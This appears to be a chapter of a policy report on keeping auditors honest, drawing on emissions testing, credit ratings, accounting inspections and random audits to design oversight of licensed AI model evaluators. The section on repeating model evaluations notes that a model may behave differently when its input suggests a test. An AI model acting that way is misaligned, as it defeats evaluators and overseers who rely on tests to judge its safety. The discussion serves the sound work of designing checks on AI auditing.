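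A client that can try several auditors can get a false pass without bribing or pressuring anyone. Suppose five auditors are available and each would wrongly pass the client one time in ten, independently of the others. A client that must accept the first result has a 10% chance of a false pass, but one that can try each auditor until one passes it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). All five auditors could be honest, because a careless mistake helps the client as much as a deliberate favour. Clients that know which auditors are lenient need fewer attempts.

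Competition can also change how auditors behave, because strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones and so either shrink or become more lenient. In the earlier inequality, R, the future business the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, grows when the client can easily leave. L, the value of the auditor's reputation, falls if competition has reduced the profits that a good reputation would earn. Both changes lower the smallest bribe the auditor would accept, perhaps below zero, in which case the auditor would report dishonestly without a bribe.

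In theory, competition can also improve audits. A sole auditor loses little by being careless, because the people who rely on its reports have nowhere else to go. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, conclude that quality could suffer from too little competition as well as too much.

### Garages with more rivals

Car exhaust tests provide the most detailed evidence. Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites for *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* and found that 27 American states licensed many private firms to test cars, 11 ran their own test centres, one did both and one gave a private firm a monopoly. States that outsource testing usually say it lowers costs and gives drivers better service and more choice.

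New York is one of the states with competing private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages there between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. The study counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year.

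Each extra rival raised a garage's pass rate by an average of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that it should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals nearby.

Garages might cluster in places where cars are in better condition, so the researchers looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. They found 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Rivals also did not affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

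Extra rivals clearly raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars. The tests read a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by erasing its fault codes. Erasing them also resets several self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on the older cars but only one on the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, which leaves less room for leniency, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test that is harder to fake seems to make competition less harmful.

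Garages probably did this without taking bribes. They paid inspectors by the hour, and undercover operations had rarely found bribes to individual inspectors. The reward was future repair work, which could be worth more than $2,200 a year for a single car. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Each extra rival raised the pass rate at garages in their first year of testing by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect at established garages. New garages had few loyal customers and could not offer an introductory discount, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year.

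Each rival adds only a little to the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in California, Mexico and New York which estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail were passed fraudulently. Separating garages by a few blocks would therefore prevent little of the cheating. But a garage with no close neighbours still competes with garages farther away. The study measured the effect of adding competitors to a market where drivers already chose their garage. Taking that choice away could reduce cheating much more.

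### Inspectors who change employers

Licensing could apply to audit firms, to the people who work for them, or to both. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, tried to separate the firm's influence from the individual's, using more than three million exhaust tests from a northern American state in 2003 and 2004. They followed 1,104 inspectors who worked at two or more garages. They estimated an adjusted pass rate for each garage from tests done by the inspectors' co-workers, then checked whether inspectors became more lenient when they moved to a more lenient garage.

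When an inspector moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 points higher, their own pass rate rose by a little under 2 points. The change was almost immediate, which suggests that it came more from instructions, incentives or supervision than from a gradual change in values. Large garages influenced inspectors over three times as much as small ones did. Inspectors who did few tests adapted much more than those who did many.

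Inspectors chose when to move and where to go, so the study cannot prove that the garage caused the change. Pierce and Snyder also acknowledge that inspectors may have influenced their garages. If the estimate is roughly right, an inspector who moves takes on only about a fifth of the difference between the two garages. In that case, if a supervisor withdraws only the firm's licence, the firm's most lenient staff may take their habits to a competitor, while disciplining only individuals leaves the firm free to press their replacements to be lenient.

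### A $20 bribe in Mexico City

Customers paid bribes at Mexico City's vehicle emissions test centres despite strict technical controls. In 2003 the city's Federal District had 80 licensed centres, 77 of them private, which tested 1.6 million vehicles. A computer read the emissions directly, so technicians could not type in a false figure. Officials made unannounced inspections, and every centre had to make video of its testing available to the public.

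Technicians got round these controls by testing a clean "donor" car and recording its readings under the details of the briber's car. Paulina Oliva found a way to detect this. A car gives similar readings each time it is tested, so when a technician uses a donor car, several consecutive results look alike even though the records list very different vehicles. Oliva's working paper *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (2012) reports this pattern at 63 of the 80 centres.

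Oliva estimated how many drivers cheated by using centres with little sign of fraud to predict how often each kind of car should pass, then comparing this with how often it did. The published article, Oliva (2015), estimates that 9.6% of owners paid a bribe and that the usual bribe was $20. The working paper applies the 9.6% figure to owners of older cars and treats it as a minimum, because drivers who wanted to cheat may have sought out corrupt centres. An official test cost about $16, so cheating cost only slightly more than another honest attempt.

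The bribe was probably cheap because drivers had so many centres to choose from. When many auditors are willing to cheat, a client need only pay the smallest bribe any of them will accept. However, Oliva assumed this competition to estimate the bribe and did not test whether it lowered the price. Her simulations suggest that honest tests are not always worth what they cost. Ending the fraud and charging more for retests would have prevented deaths valued at an estimated $1.5 million, but would have cost car owners $3.7 million.

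### Fitch and the older rating agencies

Competition might work better among credit rating agencies than among garages, because a rating's value depends on investors' trust, whereas vehicle owners care little about a garage's reputation for accuracy. For decades, Moody's and S&P, both paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, dominated the rating of company bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, though its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

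Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Where Fitch gained more of the market, their ratings rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

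Becker and Milbourn think this probably happened because the older agencies expected smaller future profits, the fall in L described earlier, and so had less reason to protect their reputations. Issuers were probably not shopping around for ratings. Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not escape a low rating by going to Fitch. Banning clients from seeking second opinions would therefore not have solved the problem.

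Other financial measures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which counts against the explanation that defaults there were already becoming harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn also found no link between Fitch's growth and booms in borrowing or profits. They found further evidence by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, so that later events could not influence the prediction.

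A later episode gives more direct evidence of what an agency will do to win back clients. In July 2011, S&P found an inconsistency in how it rated one type of bond backed by commercial property loans. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. For more than a year afterward, issuers did not hire S&P to rate these bonds. Baghai and Becker compared S&P's later ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same securities. S&P's ratings became 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher, a notch being one step on the rating scale. The difference was greatest for large deals and frequent issuers, which would bring in the most money. It did not appear in other types of commercial property bond.

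Competition does not always lower quality, though. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that insurance company ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with the only existing rater. Adding a second rater may have a different effect from adding a third. Researchers have also found that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors pay indirectly for the forecasts they use and soon learn whether they were right. By contrast, bond issuers pay for their own ratings, and a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature. Competition thus seems most dangerous where the client pays and mistakes take a long time to appear.

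### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often require audits of their suppliers' working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers around the world (figures from a summary by Hugill et al., 2021). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team was all male, had less experience or training, or had visited the supplier before.

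*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an article on the same research, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations than their colleagues, but those with more advanced degrees did not. Licensing auditors by their academic qualifications could therefore fail to select the ones who find more violations.

The study counted reported violations but did not measure how many each factory actually had. Buyers might pay for audits mainly at the factories they most distrust, which would produce the same pattern even if every auditor were honest. Still, the result agrees with the stronger evidence from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported differently depending on who appointed and paid them.

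### Licensed private auditors for AI

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set safety standards and license private regulators to apply them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance, and the non-profit Fathom has turned his idea into model legislation. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* counts both among the proposals for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to audit AI developers.

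American lawmakers have taken up the idea quickly. The table draws mainly on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight laws and proposals as of October 2026. A dash means the comparison lists nothing on that point, though the measure's full text may address it.

| Measure | Status | Who licenses the auditor | Who selects and pays | Independence | Loss of licence |
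|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | Developer, if it wants an audit | Applicants must demonstrate it | – |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, as a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations | Developer, if it wants an audit | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, with yearly audits from 2028 | No body named | – | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies | – |
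| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | Developer, if it wants an audit | Independence from the AI industry | If independence is compromised or methods become obsolete |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developer | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026, later revised, not yet law | Department of Commerce | Developer | – | – |

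Accounts differ on whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and reports that it failed. Kalkar and colleagues, writing later, list the bill as enacted, and say it puts a different state agency in charge and does not require developers to obtain an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

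The draft federal Great American AI Act proposed audits twice a year and would have protected verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed organisation for an assessment every six months. Congress had not passed the revised bill by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

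Most of these measures would let developers choose and pay their auditors, as AI Frontiers notes about the federal, California and Connecticut schemes. Some also leave audits voluntary. Illinois requires them, and much will depend on whether "financially independent" in practice rules out all fees from the developer, or only shareholdings and other business between developer and auditor.

Some proposals would let developers choose their standard as well as their auditor. Under Ohio's bill, each verification organisation would choose which risks to assess. A developer worried about its model's cyber abilities could hire an organisation that assessed other risks, and receive an honest report that omitted the main danger. Connecticut avoids this by having the state set the standards.

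### The case for private auditors

Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that rules written in advance soon become outdated. Private organisations can hire people closer to the technology, may be able to pay them more, and can revise their tests as the technology changes. Kalkar and colleagues similarly think the body that would license these organisations may need protection from government salary caps and funding limits.

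Supporters say the supervisor would guard against lenient auditors by measuring each organisation's accuracy and revoking the licences of those that gave false passes. They argue that competing for developers' business would then be safe, because an organisation that won clients through leniency would soon lose the licence it needs to serve them.

New York's garages operated under a rule of this kind. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended another 109. Garages with more competitors were still more lenient. The audits may well have prevented worse cheating, but the threat of losing a licence did not remove the incentive to be lenient to win repeat business.

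Measuring auditors' accuracy would be harder for AI than for cars. New York could draw on millions of car tests a year. If five AI developers each need two audits a year, there are only ten audits to divide among all the licensed organisations. Suppose a good organisation misses 10% of serious problems, a lenient one misses 30%, and the supervisor revokes a licence when an organisation misses three of ten known problems. The supervisor would revoke the lenient organisation's licence 62% of the time and the good one's 7% of the time. With 100 known problems and revocation at 20 misses, those rates would be about 99% and 0.2%.

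The supervisor could reach 100 cases with the hidden-danger test models described earlier, but these would measure skill more reliably than honesty. An organisation could audit the test models well, where it has no client to please, and still soften its report on a developer that pays half its costs. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in auditors' routine work so that they cannot tell which cases are real. That would be difficult when a real case involves months of contact with a well-known company, so the supervisor would also need to recheck reports on paying clients.

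Waiting for accidents would be an even worse way to judge auditors. Credit ratings became less reliable even though investors could eventually see which companies defaulted. A model that wrongly passed an audit might not cause a disaster for years, if ever, and the auditor would collect many more fees in the meantime.

The threat of revocation is also weaker when auditors are scarce, because an organisation has less to fear if it knows the supervisor cannot easily replace it. If Connecticut approved five organisations and revoked one licence, it would lose a fifth of its auditing capacity, whereas New York could close a garage and its customers could use another one nearby.

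Many licensed organisations would also be new, short of clients and unsure of surviving. New garages responded most strongly to competition, and S&P gave more generous ratings after losing its place in a market. An AI auditor's position could be more precarious than either, because a garage can survive losing one driver but an auditor might depend on two or three developers. The comparison has limits, since a false pass does not damage a garage's reputation, while a single public failure could ruin an AI auditor. However, reputation did not protect the quality of credit ratings when competition increased.

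None of this evidence counts against private expertise itself. The benefits that supporters describe come from letting specialists work outside government, which they could still do if someone other than the developer hired them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body would license auditing organisations and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. The money would come from compulsory fees, like those American drug companies pay towards the government's review of their products. AI Frontiers instead favours compulsory insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk.

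Under the fund proposal, auditors would still compete, but to satisfy the administrator. The licensing body would review randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and cases that had drawn credible complaints. An auditor whose work had serious or repeated faults would receive no new audits while the body reconsidered its licence. Measuring accuracy could do more good in this system, because a strict auditor would no longer lose its clients before the supervisor could see that it was right. Kalkar and colleagues list no such fund among the main provisions of any of the eight measures they compared.

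## Checking the auditor's work at random

Fines, lost licences and damaged reputations deter a dishonest auditor only if someone is likely to discover the false pass. This likelihood is p in the inequality for a corrupt deal, and it multiplies every penalty. The most direct way to raise p is to back-check the auditor's reports. The Gujarat audit experiment included random back-checks, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the other reforms. Better evidence on checking alone comes from accounting, road building, local government and a separate experiment with factory inspections in Gujarat.

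### How a back-check works

A supervisor first needs a complete list of reports to sample from. If a client can commission three evaluations and submit only the most flattering one, the other two will never be checked, so the supervisor should register each audit when it starts. It can then choose reports at random, including at least one from every auditor, because a simple random sample could miss a small firm for years.

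Auditors must not learn which audits will be checked while they can still change their work. The safest time for the draw is therefore after the auditor has filed the report and handed over copies of the records behind it. The draw can then be public, which stops an official from quietly sparing a favoured auditor. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) describes how Brazil's federal government chooses municipalities to audit by a public draw, held alongside the national lottery. The auditors examine money that the municipality received over the previous three or four years, so a mayor who hears the result can tidy the paperwork but can't change how the money was spent.

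The second measurement should cover the same thing as the first, soon after it, and the people making it should not know what the auditor found. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a study of Indonesian village roads, shows how much care this can take. Engineers dug samples from ten randomly chosen spots on each road. Villagers knew that researchers were studying the project, but nobody mentioned the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived. The surveyors recorded only raw figures, such as the depth of each layer of stone, and a computer later calculated how much money was missing.

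Two measurements made honestly rarely agree exactly, so the supervisor has to decide in advance how large a gap to accept. It will miss more false passes if it accepts a wide gap and accuse more honest auditors if it accepts only a narrow one. If it sets the limit after seeing the results, it can choose one that excuses a friend or punishes a critic.

When a gap exceeds the tolerance, the back-checker may be wrong, so the supervisor can ask both sides for their records and, if necessary, order a third measurement. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each review of an AI auditor's work end in one of three decisions: accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

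### How many reports to check

Suppose the supervisor re-checks a share r of reports, and a re-check exposes a false pass with probability d. A single false pass comes to light with probability rd and escapes with probability 1 − rd. If an auditor has issued k false passes, all of them escape with probability (1 − rd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

**1 − (1 − rd)^k**

The table shows the result when a re-check exposes 80% of the false passes it examines.

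| Share of reports re-checked | One false pass | Three false passes | Ten false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 41% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 100% | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Re-checking a fifth of the reports works well against an auditor who cheats habitually in a large market, but badly when five AI developers together need ten audits a year and only one of the ten is a false pass. The supervisor would have to re-check most of the reports to have a good chance of catching that one, and would still miss it one time in five after re-checking all ten.

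In the earlier invented example, the supervisor had to catch 15% of false passes to deter an auditor from giving one unprompted, and about 44% to rule out a bribe. With d at 80%, it would need to re-check 19% of reports to deter unprompted false passes and just over 55% to rule out bribes. A 20% sample would be just enough to deter an auditor who only wants to keep a client, but far too small if the client is willing to pay.

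The figures for repeated false passes can also make the deterrent look stronger than it is. An auditor planning ten false passes faces an 83% chance of exposure, but it can lose its licence only once. The risk averages about 8% per false pass, half what the auditor would face if it gave only one. The supervisor can correct this by re-checking all of an auditor's earlier reports after the first serious mismatch and penalising the auditor and client for each false pass it finds.

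The formula also assumes that each re-check succeeds or fails independently. If the back-checker uses the same weak test as the auditor, it will miss the same problem every time, and checking more reports will not help.

### Repeating a model evaluation

The cheapest way to re-check a model evaluation is to examine its records. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, advises evaluators to keep full logs of what they asked the model, how it answered and how they graded the answers, and to record the model version, the company serving it, the test code and all settings. With these records, a back-checker can see whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported, and can regrade a random sample of the answers. But even if the logs are genuine, the conclusion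 may still be wrong if the evaluator made only a weak attempt to bring out a dangerous ability.

A back-checker could also rerun the same tests. The results will vary, because models usually generate text partly at random. They vary somewhat even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove that randomness, for technical reasons such as how the provider groups users' requests. Two providers' versions of the same model may also differ materially in ability, for example because one provider has compressed it. The back-checker therefore needs the same version from the same source that the auditor used, and enough trials to tell chance variation from a false report.

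Suppose a model can complete 20% of a certain kind of dangerous task, and the evaluator and back-checker each test it on 200 fresh tasks. Their results would differ by more than 8 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance. If the supervisor tolerated gaps of up to 8 points, it would wrongly suspect about one honest evaluator in 40 of understating the danger. If a dishonest evaluator made up a result of 10%, the back-checker would catch it about 76% of the time. With only 50 tasks each, the supervisor would have to tolerate gaps of up to 16 points to protect honest evaluators equally well, and the back-checker would catch the same lie only 14% of the time.

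The most demanding re-check is a fresh attempt by a second team using its own methods. This can catch an evaluator who did not try hard, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the second team may just be more skilled. One mismatch would justify correcting the report, but an accusation of dishonesty would need a pattern over several audits. The second team also has to avoid refining its prompts on the questions it uses for the final score, which the guide calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

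Two teams can still make the same error. The guide warns that a model may change its behaviour when something in the input suggests a test, so it may behave well for both the evaluator and the back-checker. The guide also covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out evaluations of AI agents and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which matter a great deal for frontier models and are harder to repeat.

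A supervisor could combine these methods. Suppose reading the records exposes 40% of false passes, and a full repeat exposes 80%. If the supervisor read the records of every evaluation and repeated a random third of them, it would catch a single false pass 56% of the time, assuming that whether one check misses a false pass doesn't affect whether the other does. In the invented example, this would be enough to rule out a bribe.

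Re-checking an evaluation is impossible if the developer has replaced the model or refuses to let anyone else test it. Developers would therefore have to be obliged, before the first evaluation, to keep the evaluated version available for re-checking. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies funding it nor the original evaluators could veto.

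### Inspections of accounting firms

American accounting firms used to review one another under a peer review system that the profession paid for. Even large firms were reviewed only once every three years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began replacing these reviews with its own inspections in 2003, which Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) describe in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. They examine selected audits and the firm's internal quality controls, and the firm must correct the problems they find. The PCAOB publishes a report that lists faulty audits without naming the clients. It publishes criticisms of the quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

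A natural experiment offers the most useful evidence on whether inspection changes how auditors behave. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients are listed in the United States, but some foreign governments have prohibited this. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors open to inspection with those whose governments kept the PCAOB out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, and the pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

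This suggests that the prospect of inspection made auditors stricter. But unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Lamoreaux had no second measurement to check the auditors' reports against, and auditors who fear inspectors may issue some unnecessary warnings to protect themselves. Governments that kept inspectors out may also have differed from the others in ways that affected audits.

Inspections appear to improve auditors' work more than the threat of inspection alone. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. The quality of these audits rose after an auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. A firm that corrects its procedures for one group of clients may then use the better procedures for all its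 clients. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, conclude that inspections improved audits of companies' financial controls by getting firms to fix their methods. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) links more frequent inspection of small and midsize firms to more rigorous decisions by their auditors.

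Gipper and colleagues studied investors' trust rather than auditors' behaviour. They measured how far a company's share price moved, over the three days around its profit announcement, for a given surprise in the figures. The same surprise should move the price more if investors find the accounts more believable. The response rose by almost 20% at companies whose auditors had come under the new regime, compared with companies whose auditors had not.

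Other reforms and scandals of the period could have produced the same result, but several checks suggest they did not. The increase was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose accounts investors had most reason to doubt. The PCAOB also spread its first inspections of small auditors over three years, mostly at different times from the other reforms, and the increase appeared among those auditors' clients too. Still, investors can be wrong about whether auditors have become more honest.

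These studies show that inspection probably improves auditors' work, but they do not show that random selection does. As DeFond and Lennox point out, the PCAOB did not choose audits at random, so inspectors' findings may not have been representative of a firm's other work. A firm that can guess which audits inspectors will choose can also take special care over those. Inspectors mostly examine the auditor's paperwork instead of auditing the client again, and critics of the PCAOB complain that auditors respond by producing more documentation without reaching better conclusions.

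### Roads in Indonesia

Checks can also change the behaviour of the people whose work the auditors examine. In 2003 and 2004, Olken studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects. In areas Olken chose at random, the agency told every village before construction began that it would certainly audit the project and read the results aloud at a public meeting.

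In villages without this warning, about 28% of the money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate ranges from about five points to nine, depending on which parts of the project Olken counted and which statistical adjustments he used, and the lowest figure could be due to chance. Some villages were audited during construction as well as afterwards, but their results were no different from those of villages only promised an audit. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did when they arrived.

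Olken worried that auditors might take bribes too, in which case more audits would only move stolen money from village officials to auditors. He tested this by having his engineers fill in the same checklist as the government's auditors. The two sets of scores agreed well enough to suggest that the auditors were not completely corrupt. Villages that scored better on administration also had less money missing.

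Almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. In the formula, r was 100%, but a visit did not often lead to punishment. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, mostly breaches of procedure such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper bids. These findings were embarrassing but did not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Audits seemed to have much more effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending there fell to about 6%.

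The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, and officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages. Some of those relatives may have been good workers, but the result fits Olken's suggestion that officials switched from theft to favouritism. An AI developer could similarly comply with whatever a supervisor re-checks and cut corners elsewhere.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but this had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing amount only when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

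### Lotteries in Brazil

Brazilian municipalities were much less likely to be audited than the villages Olken had warned, but audits in Brazil had heavier consequences. By February 2015 the federal government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's chance of selection averaged 1.3% in each lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state.

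Because the lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice, Avis and colleagues could compare previously audited places with those being audited for the first time. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% less corruption. Municipalities with local radio or newspapers also had about 7.5% less corruption for each additional audited neighbour, presumably because news of the audit reached their mayors. These figures measure the effect of being audited or hearing about an audit nearby. They leave out any effect the lottery had on all mayors alike, because every municipality faced the same chance of selection.

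Legal punishment seems to explain most of the fall in corruption. Auditors sent their reports to prosecutors, the police and the courts, and an audit made later legal action against the municipality's officials about 20% more likely. Using a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall to fear of legal punishment and a smaller share to fear of losing the next election.

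The effect may not extend to everyone in local government. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied the same audits and found little effect on corruption by civil servants, even though they could also face severe penalties. Unlike mayors, civil servants are not elected, and prosecutors may be less interested in them.

The programme also makes it hard for its own auditors to take bribes. A central office randomly chooses the projects they examine, and they cannot switch to others without its permission. They work in teams of 10 to 15 and stay for only a week or two. The government recruits them by competitive examination, pays them well and publishes their reports online. According to Avis and colleagues, earlier research found no sign that auditors manipulated the reports.

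### Why extra inspections in Gujarat changed little

In a separate experiment in Gujarat, researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra visits from the state regulator's own inspectors, according to J-PAL's summary of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Each chosen plant was to have at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections, and the regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

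The plants complied only slightly more often with pollution limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute this weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

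The difference comes mainly from punishment. As the audit experiment showed, Gujarat's regulator severely punished plants far above the limits but rarely those slightly above. Random visits often went to plants in the second group, so inspectors found more violations that had no serious consequences for the plants. In Indonesia, the chance of an audit rose from 4% to near certainty, and auditors read out the results in front of officials and their neighbours. In Brazil, an audit could lead to a prosecution.

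The Gujarat result gives little reason to abandon random back-checks of auditors. The regulator there already had some idea which plants were dirty, whereas a supervisor new to AI auditing may have no idea which evaluators are lenient. Random checks would give it an unbiased estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, and evaluators could not predict them. The simulations also assume a regulator that is trying to reduce pollution, but a captured supervisor could use its discretion to protect a favoured company. Once a supervisor has some results, it could keep part of its budget for random checks and spend the rest on suspicious or high-stakes cases, much as Kalkar and colleagues suggest.

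### When the inspection list leaks

Clients and auditors can also corrupt the people who check on them. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had performed poorly in PCAOB inspections. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 who brought confidential information, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. A second PCAOB employee, seeking a job at KPMG, leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017.

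Partners at KPMG used the 2016 list to recheck the papers for audits they had already signed off, hoping inspectors would find fewer faults. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner who was told that one of her audits was on the new list reported the leak. In 2019 the commission fined KPMG $50 million for the scheme and for cheating by staff on internal training exams.

Leaking the list of audits chosen for inspection does more harm than lowering r would. An auditor who has the list can fix those audits and neglect the others, so the inspection gives the supervisor false reassurance about the whole firm. Heavier penalties would not help much, because the auditor can limit any cheating to audits that won't be inspected.

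The leak would have helped KPMG less if the firm had been required to file a locked copy of its papers before anyone chose which audits to inspect. A supervisor can also draw a few extra cases at the last moment and tell only a separate team. If those cases turn out much worse than the ones on the original list, the list has probably leaked. Detecting a leak this way would take several years of results in a market as small as AI auditing.

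### How officials undid a check on nurses

A supervisor can also defeat a check without altering the measurements. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes an attempt to get government nurses in the Indian district of Udaipur to turn up for work. A local non-profit, Seva Mandir, monitored their attendance, and the district government agreed to punish the worst absentees. At first this worked extremely well.

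After a few months, however, the local health administration began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they did not have to be at their posts. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect. Seva Mandir had kept recording who was present, but officials were excusing absences that would otherwise have cost nurses money.

An AI supervisor could do the same with waivers. It might accept that a test did not apply to a particular model, or let a developer release the model first and finish the evaluation later. Some waivers would be reasonable, as some of the nurses' exempt days no doubt were. But if the supervisor publishes how many it grants, to whom and why, outsiders can see when the number starts to rise.

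### The unpublished American review framework

The dispute over a federal review of frontier models in the United States is about how much of the check should be secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. Semafor reported on 4 August that the officials had finished on schedule and planned to brief companies that day. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework.

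On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that national security or confidentiality might justify withholding some parts, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the standards and how the reviews would work. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller developers and "enable regulatory capture".

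Secrecy is useful when it keeps information from the party under review. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, just as KPMG could improve the audits on the list. But a developer would get little help in cheating if the rules were published on what standard a model must meet, who judges it, and what happens if it fails. Under the August plan, the companies would have learned about the framework and the public would not, so the secrecy would mainly have kept out people who might notice favouritism.

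Outsiders would have difficulty finding out if a company had captured the reviewers, though the letter does not show that any has. If a developer persuaded officials to drop an awkward test, nobody outside could compare the review with the rules. The reviews are also voluntary, so officials have a reason to keep developers content enough to take part.

Favouritism would be harder to hide if a second body could repeat the reviews. This could be a government institute in another country or a qualified evaluator paid by an independent fund, as long as it could test the same version of the model and publish whether it agreed with the original review. The supervisor should have no say over when the second body repeats a review or which model it chooses, because a captured supervisor could direct it to the reviews that were honest.

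## Rewards and penalties for the auditor

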